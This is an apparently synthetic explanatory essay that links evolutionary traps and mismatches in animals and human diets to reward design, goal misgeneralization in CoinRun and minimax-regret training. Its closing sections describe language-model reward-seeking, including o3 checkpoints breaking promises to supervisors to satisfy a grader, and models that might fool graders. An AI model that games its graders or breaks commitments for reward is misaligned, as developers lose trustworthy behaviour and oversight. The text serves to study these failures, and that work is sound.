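Evolution tunes drives as well. An animal has to choose a mate or a place for its eggs before it can know how many offspring will result, so it relies on cues, such as a colour or smell, that led its ancestors to good choices. When people change the surroundings, the same cues can lead to bad choices.

### Mismatches and traps

An evolutionary mismatch is a trait that helped fitness in ancestral conditions but now harms it or no longer helps. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) introduced a narrower term, the evolutionary trap, for bad choices that animals make because a formerly reliable cue has become misleading. A thick coat in a warming climate is a mismatch but not a trap, because the animal does not choose it. *Evolution of the polycrisis* notes that researchers mostly use "trap" for other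 species and "mismatch" for humans.

National Geographic (2013), reporting on a review of evolutionary traps by Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih, describes a Cuban tree frog that tried to eat a Christmas light. Natural selection had shaped the frog's response to small glowing things long before Christmas lights existed.

*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) distinguishes two degrees of trap. In a severe trap, animals prefer the worse option, and in an equal-preference trap, they choose it as readily as the better one. Suppose a bird settles wherever the leaves look fresh, because fresh leaves usually mean plenty of insects. If foresters spray half the wood with insecticide, the bird is equally likely to settle in either half, which is an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten,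 the bird will prefer the half with no food, which is a severe trap. The empty boxes that gave an agent more reward than full ones at b = 0.5 would also be a severe trap.

To demonstrate a trap, a researcher has to show that animals prefer one option to another or choose it just as often, that fitness differs between the two, and that animals do worse with that option. Robertson and Hutto checked 45 papers that claimed to have found a trap or were cited as examples. Only eight had a reasonable measure of preference. Eighteen relied on how densely animals lived in each habitat, which can be misleading because dominant animals may push weaker ones out of the places they all prefer. Five papers met all three conditions.

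The evidence has grown since then. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, found 43 papers that demonstrated traps, covering 100 species. About half of these species are threatened, compared with 12% of birds and 20% of mammals. Biologists may have studied rare animals more closely, so the difference does not show that traps endanger species.

A claim of mismatch also needs evidence about the past. Meeting the three conditions shows that animals now choose badly, but not that the same preference once helped their ancestors. Nobody can measure the ancestors' fitness directly, so the best substitute is usually to study a related population that still lives in the old environment.

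### Mayflies on a dry road

Adult mayflies live only briefly, and the females lay their eggs on water, in packets of 6,000 to 9,000. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes a field experiment beside a creek near Budapest in which six species laid their eggs on a dry road instead, where the eggs die.

They suspected that polarized light was the cause. Light reflected off water vibrates mostly horizontally, and many water insects use this to find water. Smooth, dark asphalt reflects light in much the same way.

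To test this, Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road, each 1 × 2 metres, and changed their order at random. They repeatedly counted how many mayflies landed on a 10 × 10 cm patch of each sheet within 30 seconds. They also measured how bright each material was compared with aluminium foil and how much of its reflected light was polarized. The table shows the total landings of one species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, on three evenings. A dash means that the material was not laid out.

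| Surface | Brightness | Polarization | 23 May 1996 | 17 June 1996 | 11 May 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 530 | 217 | 651 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18% | 15% | – | 38 | – |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | – | – | 29 |
| Shiny white plastic | 98% | 8% | 10 | – | – |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | – | 3 | 2 |
| Aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 4 | – | 12 |

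The dry asphalt itself had a brightness of 26% and a polarization of 31%.

When Kriska and colleagues held the black plastic vertically, so that its reflected light was no longer horizontally polarized, it stopped attracting mayflies. Darkness can't explain the landings, because the matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic and attracted few mayflies. Shininess can't either, because the mayflies ignored the foil and the white plastic. Smell is an unlikely explanation, because the black and white plastic were the same polymer, and the sheets did not differ in temperature.

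The researchers also caught mayflies above the black plastic and released them over other sheets. The insects left and returned to the black plastic. Mayflies released over a second black sheet went on breeding there, so being caught had not driven the others away. After the evening's swarming, mayflies rested on all the materials equally, which shows that only breeding mayflies preferred the black plastic.

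Robertson and Hutto class the road as a severe trap because asphalt polarizes light more evenly than a rippling creek and so may look more like water than real water does. The experiment by Kriska and colleagues supports this only indirectly, because they counted landings on sheets and did not include the creek as an option. Their results are stronger evidence of which cue mayflies follow than of whether mayflies prefer roads to creeks. Mayflies were also drawn to the open sky above the road and to its warmth, which kept them active for about 15 minutes longer.

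The mayfly's attraction to polarized light is also not clearly a reward. Animals learn what to do from rewards, but a mayfly may respond to the light without learning anything. In reinforcement learning terms, the attraction would then be closer to a policy that evolution has tuned.

### How animals get out of traps, or fail to

Learning helps only if an animal gets another chance and can see the result of its choice. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives the example of frogs that leave a pond after laying their eggs, so they never find out whether it now dries out before the tadpoles mature.

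Learning can make a trap worse. Gannets and other seabirds learn to follow fishing boats and eat the discarded fish, which are easy to get but a poor diet for their chicks. To stop, a gannet would have to learn to avoid something that rewards it every time. This is a closer parallel to a misfiring intrinsic reward than the mayflies are, because a better learner would follow the boats more reliably.

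Some animals learn to avoid new dangers that people introduce. In Australia, many predators die from eating cane toads, a poisonous introduced species. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, compared rainbowfish from a population that lives alongside the toads with fish from one that does not. The first group already avoided toad tadpoles when the tests began, and the second learned to after repeated exposure. But the first group also attacked fewer native tadpoles, so they may have been giving up safe food.

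Populations can also evolve to escape a trap. In *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance*, Kruitwagen, Beukeboom and colleagues (2022) simulated a trap created by an invasive host for wasps that lay their eggs inside other insects. Depending on the conditions, the wasps may evolve to avoid the host, their young may evolve to survive in it, or neither may happen.

Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, bred spider mites in the laboratory for ten generations under three kinds of selection on their choice of host plant. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato throughout, even though cucumber became the wrong choice during the experiment.

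*Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes a butterfly population in Nevada that had the opposite problem. Edith's checkerspot butterflies at Schneider's Meadow originally laid their eggs on *Collinsia*, a small annual plant that often withers before the caterpillars have finished feeding. Cattle ranchers then introduced a plantain, *Plantago lanceolata*, which stays green for longer. Caterpillars grew about 18% more slowly on it but survived better.

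Nearby populations had never encountered the plantain, which made a comparison with ancestral conditions possible. None of the females tested from those populations preferred it, though about 20% accepted both plants equally. At Schneider's Meadow, about 7% preferred it in 1982 and about 50% in 1990. The change was at least partly genetic, since it also appeared in butterflies raised on *Collinsia* in the laboratory. By 2005, every female tested preferred the plantain.

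That year the meadow changed owners and the cattle left. Grass grew up around 96% of the plantains, and the spots where the butterflies would have laid eggs were more than 7°C cooler than those on exposed plants. Searches from 2008 to 2012 found no butterflies. *Collinsia* grew on drier ground that the grass did not cover, so the population would probably have survived if some females had still laid eggs on it.

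Singer and Parmesan infer the cause of the extinction from similar declines in other butterflies, not from an experiment. Their explanation is more convincing because they had predicted in 1993 that the butterflies could come to depend on the ranchers in this way. They also point out that the old preference was risky. After a severe frost in 1988, the population survived for several years only in a small sheltered area where no *Collinsia* grew.

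Singer and Parmesan say that this case fits no published definition of a trap, because the new plant was good for the butterflies from the start. Robertson and Blumstein count it as one anyway. Either way, evolution had tuned the preference correctly for a meadow with cattle, and nothing there selected against dependence on the cattle. In 2013 or 2014, butterflies from elsewhere recolonised the site, and all nine groups of caterpillars that Singer and Parmesan found were on *Collinsia*.

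People who want to free animals from a trap can rarely change what the animals prefer, so they usually change the surroundings. Male giant jewel beetles in Australia used to try to mate with brown beer bottles that had bumps around the base resembling the surface of a female. According to Robertson and Blumstein, the males went back to females after the manufacturer removed the bumps. Solar panels attract egg-laying water insects for the same reason asphalt does, and adding a white grid to the panels eliminates the attraction.

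### Appetite and processed food

Human appetite is also usually explained as a mismatch. *The evolution of personality disorders* says that the yearning for fat and carbohydrates that once led people to game and fruit now leads them to fast food and pastries, "sparking an obesity epidemic". This explanation makes claims about what people eat now, how that affects their fitness, and why the appetite evolved, but feeding trials test only the first.

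The best-known trial is *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019). Ultra-processed foods are industrial products such as packaged snacks, sweetened cereals and reconstituted meat. Twenty adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks, with two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order. They could eat as much as they liked. Hall and colleagues matched the meals served on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt.

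Participants ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg in two weeks, while they lost 0.9 kg on the other diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, and protein intake hardly changed.

This trial is strong evidence about intake over a few weeks, because each participant tried both diets and the staff measured what they ate. A craving for sugar and fat, the usual explanation, can't fully explain the difference in intake, because both diets offered the same amounts of these nutrients and participants rated the diets as about equally pleasant. Participants ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in them had more calories per gram. Either difference might have mattered, but the trial did not separate their effects.

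*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight and cardiometabolic health* (Dicken et al., 2025) reports a longer trial in England that found a smaller effect. Fifty-five overweight or obese adults had minimally processed and ultra-processed diets delivered to their homes, each for eight weeks. Both diets followed the national dietary guidelines. Participants lost about 2% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one. Processing still made a difference, but an ultra-processed diet that met the guidelines did not make people gain weight on average.

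Neither trial would pass Robertson and Hutto's test for a trap. The trials did not measure preference, because participants did not choose between the diets, and they did not measure how many surviving children participants had. Obesity is bad for health, but much of the harm comes after people have had their children, so its effect on fitness could be much smaller than its effect on health.

The trials also didn't test an ancestral diet. The minimally processed meals were modern food too, and what people ate in the past varied with place and season. The trials can't show why people evolved a strong appetite for energy-rich food. It plausibly helped them survive shortages, but the participants would have eaten the same 500 extra calories if it had evolved for some other reason. A simple mismatch explanation also has to account for the many people who stay lean in the same surroundings.

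### Small families and later generations

The effect on fitness is easier to measure for reproduction. Contraception separates sex from having children, and people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could raise. This looks like an extreme mismatch, but according to some evolutionary accounts, having few children may leave a family with more descendants in the long run, because parents can give each child more money and education and those children do better.

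Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society*. They used Swedish records of about 14,000 people born between 1915 and 1929 and of their descendants, covering four generations in all. People from smaller families did better socially and economically, and so did their descendants. The advantage was largest in families that were already well off.

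However, having more children strongly predicted having more later descendants, and the success of children from small families did not make up for their smaller number.

If one couple has two children and another has four, the children in the smaller family need to have twice as many children each as those in the larger family to produce the same number of grandchildren. Wealth would have to double their fertility to do that.

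The records are observational, and parents who chose to have small families may have differed from other parents in other ways. Four generations are also too few to rule out a benefit that appears only in a rare disaster, when wealthy families might survive better. But for the period they cover, the records are direct evidence against the idea that small families maximise fitness.

Counting people's descendants doesn't show which drive leads them to have small families. Contraception may let them satisfy a desire for sex without having children. Or they may want their children to succeed in a society where success is expensive, which also fits Goodman and colleagues' results. In the past, both desires could have led to more descendants.

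### Why dissatisfaction might be useful

People quickly get used to improvements in their lives, and they compare what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used the optimal reward framework to ask why evolution would favour such habits. They gave simulated agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the extrinsic reward, such as 1 for being at the food, and Q is the agent's current estimate of the value of its action. The second term represents habituation: the same food brings less reward once the agent expects it. The third represents comparison with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of the weights, along with different aspiration levels, and scored each agent only by the extrinsic reward it collected over its lifetime.

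The agents were Q-learners on grids with one source of food and a few harmful cells. The table shows the average score of the best agent of each kind. Lifetimes differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| World | Extrinsic reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
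| 7 × 7, agent moved to a random cell after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| 7 × 7, food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| 13 × 13, agent moved to a random cell after each meal | very low | very low | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. With an aspiration level of 0.95, every step without food gives a reward of −0.95. The agent's estimates for visited cells soon become negative, while those for unvisited cells are still zero, so it moves to new cells. An agent with only the extrinsic reward gets zero everywhere until it happens to find the food.

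A short calculation, which is not from Dubey and colleagues, shows that this kind of comparison is a case of potential-based shaping. Give every state the same potential, Φ = ρ/(1 − γ). The shaping bonus is then

γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = −ρ

which is exactly what comparison subtracts at every step. A fixed aspiration level therefore can't change which policy is optimal. By Wiewiora's proof, it has the same effect as raising all the agent's initial estimates by Φ, which is 95 when ρ is 0.95 and γ is 0.99. Dubey and colleagues report that comparison cannot be reduced to optimistic initial estimates. In this special case, though, the two are equivalent if the estimates start at the right level.

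Any harm from a fixed aspiration level must therefore come from how the agent learns, as it did on the large grid. In a version where each meal sent the agent back to its starting area, it visited that area so often that its estimates there became very low. It then began to avoid the food, because eating led back to the start. From the cell next to the food, one agent took three steps to reach the food instead of one. In a four-cell version with an aspiration level deliberately set too high, the agent behaved optimally at step 20, badly at steps 60 and 80, and optimally again at step 100.

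Habituation prevented this aversion. If the agent expects a cell to be very bad and gets zero there, the habituation term is positive and raises its estimate again. Habituation also helps when the food moves, because an agent that values the old location less leaves it sooner.

But unlike comparison, habituation can change the optimal policy. For an agent with habituation alone, the estimates settle where

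Q = (w₂r + γ · max Q′) / (1 + w₂)

where max Q′ is the value of the best next action. This is the usual formula for Q-values with a rescaled reward and a discount factor of γ/(1 + w₂) instead of γ. In the world where the food moved, the best weight for habituation alone was 0.9, which lowers a discount factor of 0.99 to about 0.52. A reward ten steps away then counts for about 0.15% of its full value, compared with 90% without habituation.

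Such short-sightedness does little harm when there is only one source of food, since the agent should take a short route to it anyway. But an agent might have to choose between a meal worth 1 that is 3 steps away and a meal worth 10 that is 12 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the larger meal is worth about nine times as much as the smaller one. With a factor of 0.52, it is worth about 3% as much, so the agent takes the small meal. None of the grids included such a choice, and Dubey and colleagues say that they did not study in detail how discounting interacts with habituation.

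The best aspiration level for comparison alone also varied greatly between worlds, from 0.9 when the agent could stay at the food to 0.05 when it had to find its way back on the small grid and 0.001 when it had to do so on the large one. Dubey and colleagues ran a new search in each world and did not test the winning rewards from one world in another. But they showed that on the small grid where the agent had to find its way back, an aspiration level well above or below the best one lowered the score.

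Dubey and colleagues also tested comparison on a simpler problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with random payoffs. When the options differed widely, comparison raised the total payoff from 4,384 to 4,649. When they were all nearly as good as the best one, comparison made almost no difference to the total (4,792 without it, 4,786 with it), but the comparing agent's own reward was much lower. If that reward stands for happiness, as they assume for the sake of argument, the agent was unhappy without earning more.

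When the payoffs drifted constantly, an agent with a fixed aspiration level scored 30,880, less than the 32,220 scored by an agent with none. The best agent scored 34,609. It started with an aspiration level of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at every step, so it collected more and more while its own reward kept falling.

These results show that habituation and comparison can be useful to a learner, but not that they evolved for this reason. The agents explored only by choosing a random action now and then, so almost any push towards new places would have helped. On the problem with widely differing options, a standard method that favours uncertain options scored 4,876, more than any of the agents that used comparison. Dubey and colleagues also cite an economic model in which evolution favours relative judgements because the agent can feel only a limited range of happiness and cannot distinguish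 values that are close together.

They suggest that overconsumption would be hard to reduce if habituation and comparison are deeply rooted in the mind. The simulations cannot test that, because collecting more always raised an agent's score. Finding out when wanting more becomes harmful would require a score that includes the downsides of consumption, such as food running out when an agent eats too much.

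## CoinRun and agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can learn well from a correct reward and still end up pursuing something else that accompanied the reward during training. In a new setting, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for. This is called goal misgeneralization, and it differs from the failures so far, in which either the reward favoured the wrong behaviour after a shift or the agent could not learn from it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The best known of these uses a simple video game.

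### A coin that was always at the end

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) designed the game CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin.

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps, until they reached the coin reliably. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function was unchanged and still correct, so an agent that missed the coin earned nothing.

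How often the agent gets the coin is a poor measure of what it is aiming for, because the coin often lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with moved coins. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and, after passing it, kept moving to the right.

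Langosco and colleagues used a similar baseline, how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin a little less often than this baseline implies, even after training only with coins at the end of the level.

They also trained agents with randomly placed coins in some levels. When just 2% of levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) had them, agents missed far fewer coins in the test, and larger shares helped more. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) spread coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level during training, and the agent still found coins anywhere in a level.

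A little variety in training is not always enough, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to search a maze for cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner during training, the mouse still tended to go to the corner in the test. It kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

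### What the agent was pursuing

The CoinRun results fit two explanations equally well. The agent may have learned to run to the right, or it may have learned to run to the wall at the end. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 test episodes and ran through it every time.

PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the agent passed through the wall, where the coin had been during training. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. So the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall, while the actor had learned to run right. "The agent's goal" is therefore a simplification, because the two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin.

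Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal. They compare two explanations of its movements. In the first, the agent is heading for some square of a grid, with occasional random moves. In the second, it is following a fixed rule for reacting to the square in front of it. If the first explanation is more probable but the agent earns little reward, they count this as goal misgeneralization. On a small grid, the test correctly classified a policy that walked to the goal's old location as pursuing a goal, and a policy that wandered at random until it met a memorised path as not pursuing one. The calculation soon becomes impractical as environments get larger, so in CoinRun they had to judge by behaviour.

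### Keys without chests

The example closest to intrinsic rewards is a maze called Keys and Chests. Opening a chest earns the agent a reward and uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying. Because of discounting, each detour reduced the value of the chests it opened later.

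A designer might well have added an intrinsic reward for collecting keys, since doing so helps the agent open chests. Nobody did, but the agent behaved much as if someone had. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that are simpler than the intended one or that they can achieve more often, and cite Singh and colleagues' work on optimal rewards for the second point. An intrinsic reward is useful to a designer because it gives the agent something to learn from more often, and this same property can lead an agent to adopt a substitute goal by itself.

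The two problems have similar causes. Tuning could not determine whether the reward per opened box should be 0.2 or 0.5. In CoinRun, the reward is fixed and correct, but training does not determine which goal the agent learns, because "get the coin" and "run right" produce the same behaviour during training.

### Four combinations

Both the reward and the learned goal can be judged by the same standard, which is whether pursuing it in the new environment serves the designer's objective. This gives four combinations:

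| | Learned goal is right | Learned goal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward is right** | After training with coins in varied places, the CoinRun agent goes to the coin | After training with coins only at the end, it runs past the coin |
| **Reward is wrong** | With 0.5 per opened box, an agent that has learned only to look for food ignores the empty boxes | With the same reward, an agent that maximises it opens empty boxes and eats nothing |

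The agent at the bottom right has learned exactly what its reward encourages. A perfect learner would do the same, so the reward is entirely at fault. At the top right, by contrast, a perfect learner would get the coin.

A designer can distinguish these cases by measuring reward and objective separately in the new environment. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it. The CoinRun agent does badly on both measures. The agent that opens empty boxes does well on its reward but badly on the objective, and the agent that ignores empty boxes gets the opposite results.

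In other failures, the agent pursues no goal competently. With the reset action in MiniGrid, the best policy still solved the task, but most agents never learned to act much better than random.

When both the reward and the learning are off, the errors can add up or cancel. Suppose a designer cares only about chests, and an agent that already holds a key has to choose between a path with one chest and a path with two useless keys. The chest is worth 1 to the agent. Whether it takes the keys depends on what the reward pays for a key and on how far the agent's learned valuation differs from that:

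| Reward per key | Error in learning | Value of a key to the agent | Two keys against one chest | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 0.3 | 0.6 < 1 | chest |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 < 1 | chest |
| 0.3 | +0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 > 1 | keys |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 < 1 | chest |

The errors in the first two rows don't change the agent's choice on their own, but they do when combined in the third. In the last row, the reward for keys is set so high that an agent following it exactly would choose them, and the agent opens the chest only because it has learned to undervalue keys. Real networks may not store values this neatly, but the example shows why testing the reward and the learner separately can miss a failure, and why good behaviour doesn't prove that the reward is right.

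### What more learning corrects

Learning changes an agent's policy but not its reward function. If a CoinRun agent keeps training in levels where the coin has been moved, it earns 10 when it hits the coin and nothing when it misses. It will hit many coins by accident, which gives it many rewarded examples to learn from, so training can correct its goal without any change to the reward function.

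More training on a wrong reward does the opposite. An agent rewarded 0.5 per opened box gets better at finding empty boxes. In the last row of the table, further learning would raise the value of a key from 0.3 towards 0.6, so the agent would start choosing keys over the chest. To correct this, someone has to compare the agent's behaviour with the designer's objective and change the reward, for example by tuning it again with empty boxes present. Training on the objective itself would also work if the agent can learn from it, but that amounts to replacing the reward.

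Even a correct reward helps only while the agent is receiving it and learning from it. Langosco and colleagues' agents were not trained during the tests, so they could not learn from missing the coin.

### Training on the levels where the agent falls short

Even if moving the coin in 2% of levels can prevent most of the problem, a designer who hasn't thought of the substitute goal may not know which levels to include. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study a training rule that looks for such levels automatically.

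The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return there and the return that π gets:

regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Standard training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

best π = arg min over π of max over θ of regret(π, θ)

Suppose a mouse earns 1 for finding the cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99% of levels and elsewhere in the rest. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stops there has an average return of 0.99. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could stop at this policy, which would earn nothing if the cheese were always elsewhere. But in any level where the cheese is elsewhere, the policy's regret is 1, the highest possible value, so it is among the worst policies under the minimax rule.

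Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two general results about this problem. Let α be the share of training levels that distinguish the two goals, and let ε be how far training may stop short of the optimum. If α is at most ε, standard training can end with a policy that pursues the wrong goal. But any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum gets within ε of the best average return on every distribution over the same levels. This second result assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, and the bound is weaker when it can't. The first result doesn't establish how often standard training fails, because that depends on which goals the learner tends to pick up.

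Regret works better here than the return in the worst level. An adversary that minimizes return could choose mazes with no path to the cheese, where every policy gets zero and the agent learns nothing. The regret in such a maze is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret avoids it.

### How well it works in practice

Nobody can check every policy in every level, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested approximations in three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and usually on a dish in the second, and the third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

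The standard method sampled levels at random in these proportions. The first regret-based method stored the levels where the agent's estimated regret was highest and trained the agent on them. The second, ACCEL, also generated new levels by making small random changes to the stored ones. For both regret-based methods, Abdel Sadek and colleagues either estimated regret as the best return so far in a level minus the current return, or used a program to calculate the best possible return exactly.

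For standard training to produce the right goal, about 10% of levels had to be distinguishing in the corner and Keys and Chests worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, all the regret-based methods worked with 1%, and some worked with less. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds, even at 0.001%.

However, ACCEL did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests when it used estimated regret. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and only 3 chests, so agents rarely achieved a high return there by chance. The best return so far therefore underestimated the achievable return, and estimated regret could be low even on levels where the agent was doing badly. ACCEL's greater freedom to choose levels seems to have made this worse.

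The methods also need to encounter distinguishing levels. When there were none in training, the methods failed unless ACCEL's changes to the levels could create some, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that the designer has a simulator, or something like it, that can produce such levels.

They also assume that the reward is reliable in those levels, the assumption that matters most for tuned rewards. If each opened box gives a reward of 0.5, an agent that ignores empty boxes collects 0.15 per step when it could collect 0.25, so its regret is 0.10 per step. Regret-based training would select environments with empty boxes and teach the agent to stop eating. Because the method makes the agent follow its reward more reliably, it can correct a wrong goal but can also make a wrong reward more harmful.

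### Language models and their graders

Language models can learn much more general shortcuts than running right. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores their answers, for example by running tests on a program. A model that has learned this can try to work out what the grader checks for and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a reward-seeking model behaves like one that is trying to do the task.

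Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A boat in a video game that learned to spin in circles for points was reward hacking, but it had no concept of a grader, so it was not seeking reward in this sense. A model that considers cheating on its tests but decides against it because the grader would notice is seeking reward without hacking. The standard CoinRun agent neither seeks reward nor hacks it.

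Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model is seeking reward by changing its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. Each copy then worked on coding tasks where it could either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete the task.

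The models were saved versions, or checkpoints, from one training run of OpenAI's o3, a run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing: about twice as high for the early checkpoint and almost 70 times as high for the late one.

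The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because models infer one party's preferences from another's. If a model reads only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may infer that users like it too and adopt it for their sake. In early tests with documents about a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and followed it.

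Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training, so later checkpoints were not simply more obedient to whatever the documents described.

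The trend was stronger in some sets of tasks than in others, and all the tasks involved coding. In the promise experiment, the early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty. This makes the early checkpoint's two percentages harder to interpret, but the contrast at the late checkpoint is too large to explain this way.

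The results may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make a model more reward-seeking, or at least not enough for this method to detect.

### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

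*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. More diverse training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a model makes 100,000 training attempts, and any strategy takes 1,000 attempts to learn. With 10 environments, the model makes 10,000 attempts in each, enough to learn a separate trick for each one. With 1,000 environments, it makes only 100 attempts in each, too few to learn a separate trick for any of them. But all 100,000 attempts help it learn a strategy that carries over fully between environments.

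*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy model. Each attempt either involves reasoning about reward or does not. If p is the share of attempts that do, and q₁ and q₀ are the average rewards with and without such reasoning, the basic dynamics are

change in p ∝ p(1 − p)(q₁ − q₀)

Both q₁ and q₀ increase with practice. If p starts out tiny, it grows slowly at first, and the direct approach may become perfect in the meantime. The difference q₁ − q₀ is then zero or negative, and reward-seeking stops spreading. Adding environments makes reward-seeking spread faster because practicing it in one environment also helps in the others. In the simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to take over when it was rarer at the start.

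The outcome depends on two uncertain assumptions: that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that it carries over between environments at least as well as direct skills do. A habit of working out what the user wants would also apply almost everywhere, so varied environments might favour it too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in all contexts, because it gets reinforced in more of them. That argument supports any general goal, good or bad.

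### What this means for varying the environments

The usual advice is to train in more varied environments, which works in CoinRun because an agent that always runs right loses reward when the coin is elsewhere. But a model that correctly anticipates its grader loses no reward in any environment. Højmark and colleagues therefore doubt that widening the training distribution is enough to remove reward-seeking. Minimax regret has the same limitation because it calculates regret from the reward, so a model that always gets the highest reward has zero regret.

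Varied training environments still help against narrow substitutes for the intended goal, such as a direction, a colour or a surplus of keys. If the model learns to seek reward instead, it will behave well wherever an accurate grader is present. *Physics of RL* notes that a reward-seeker might also behave well elsewhere, for instance if it asks itself what a good grader would reward. The danger is greatest where there is no grader or the model can fool the one present. Adding environments with unreliable graders would increase the danger, because the model would get more reward by satisfying the grader than by doing what the developers want.

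Designers who add environments therefore also need to check the rewards in them and test what the model does when its beliefs about the grader change. Højmark and colleagues compared earlier and later points in one training run, so their results cannot separate the effect of variety from that of more training. *Physics of RL* proposes testing this more directly by giving models different initial tendencies to reason about reward, training them on smaller or larger sets of environments, and seeing whether a weaker tendency is enough for reward-seeking to take over when there are more environments.

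## Whether evolved human drives predict the goals of trained AI

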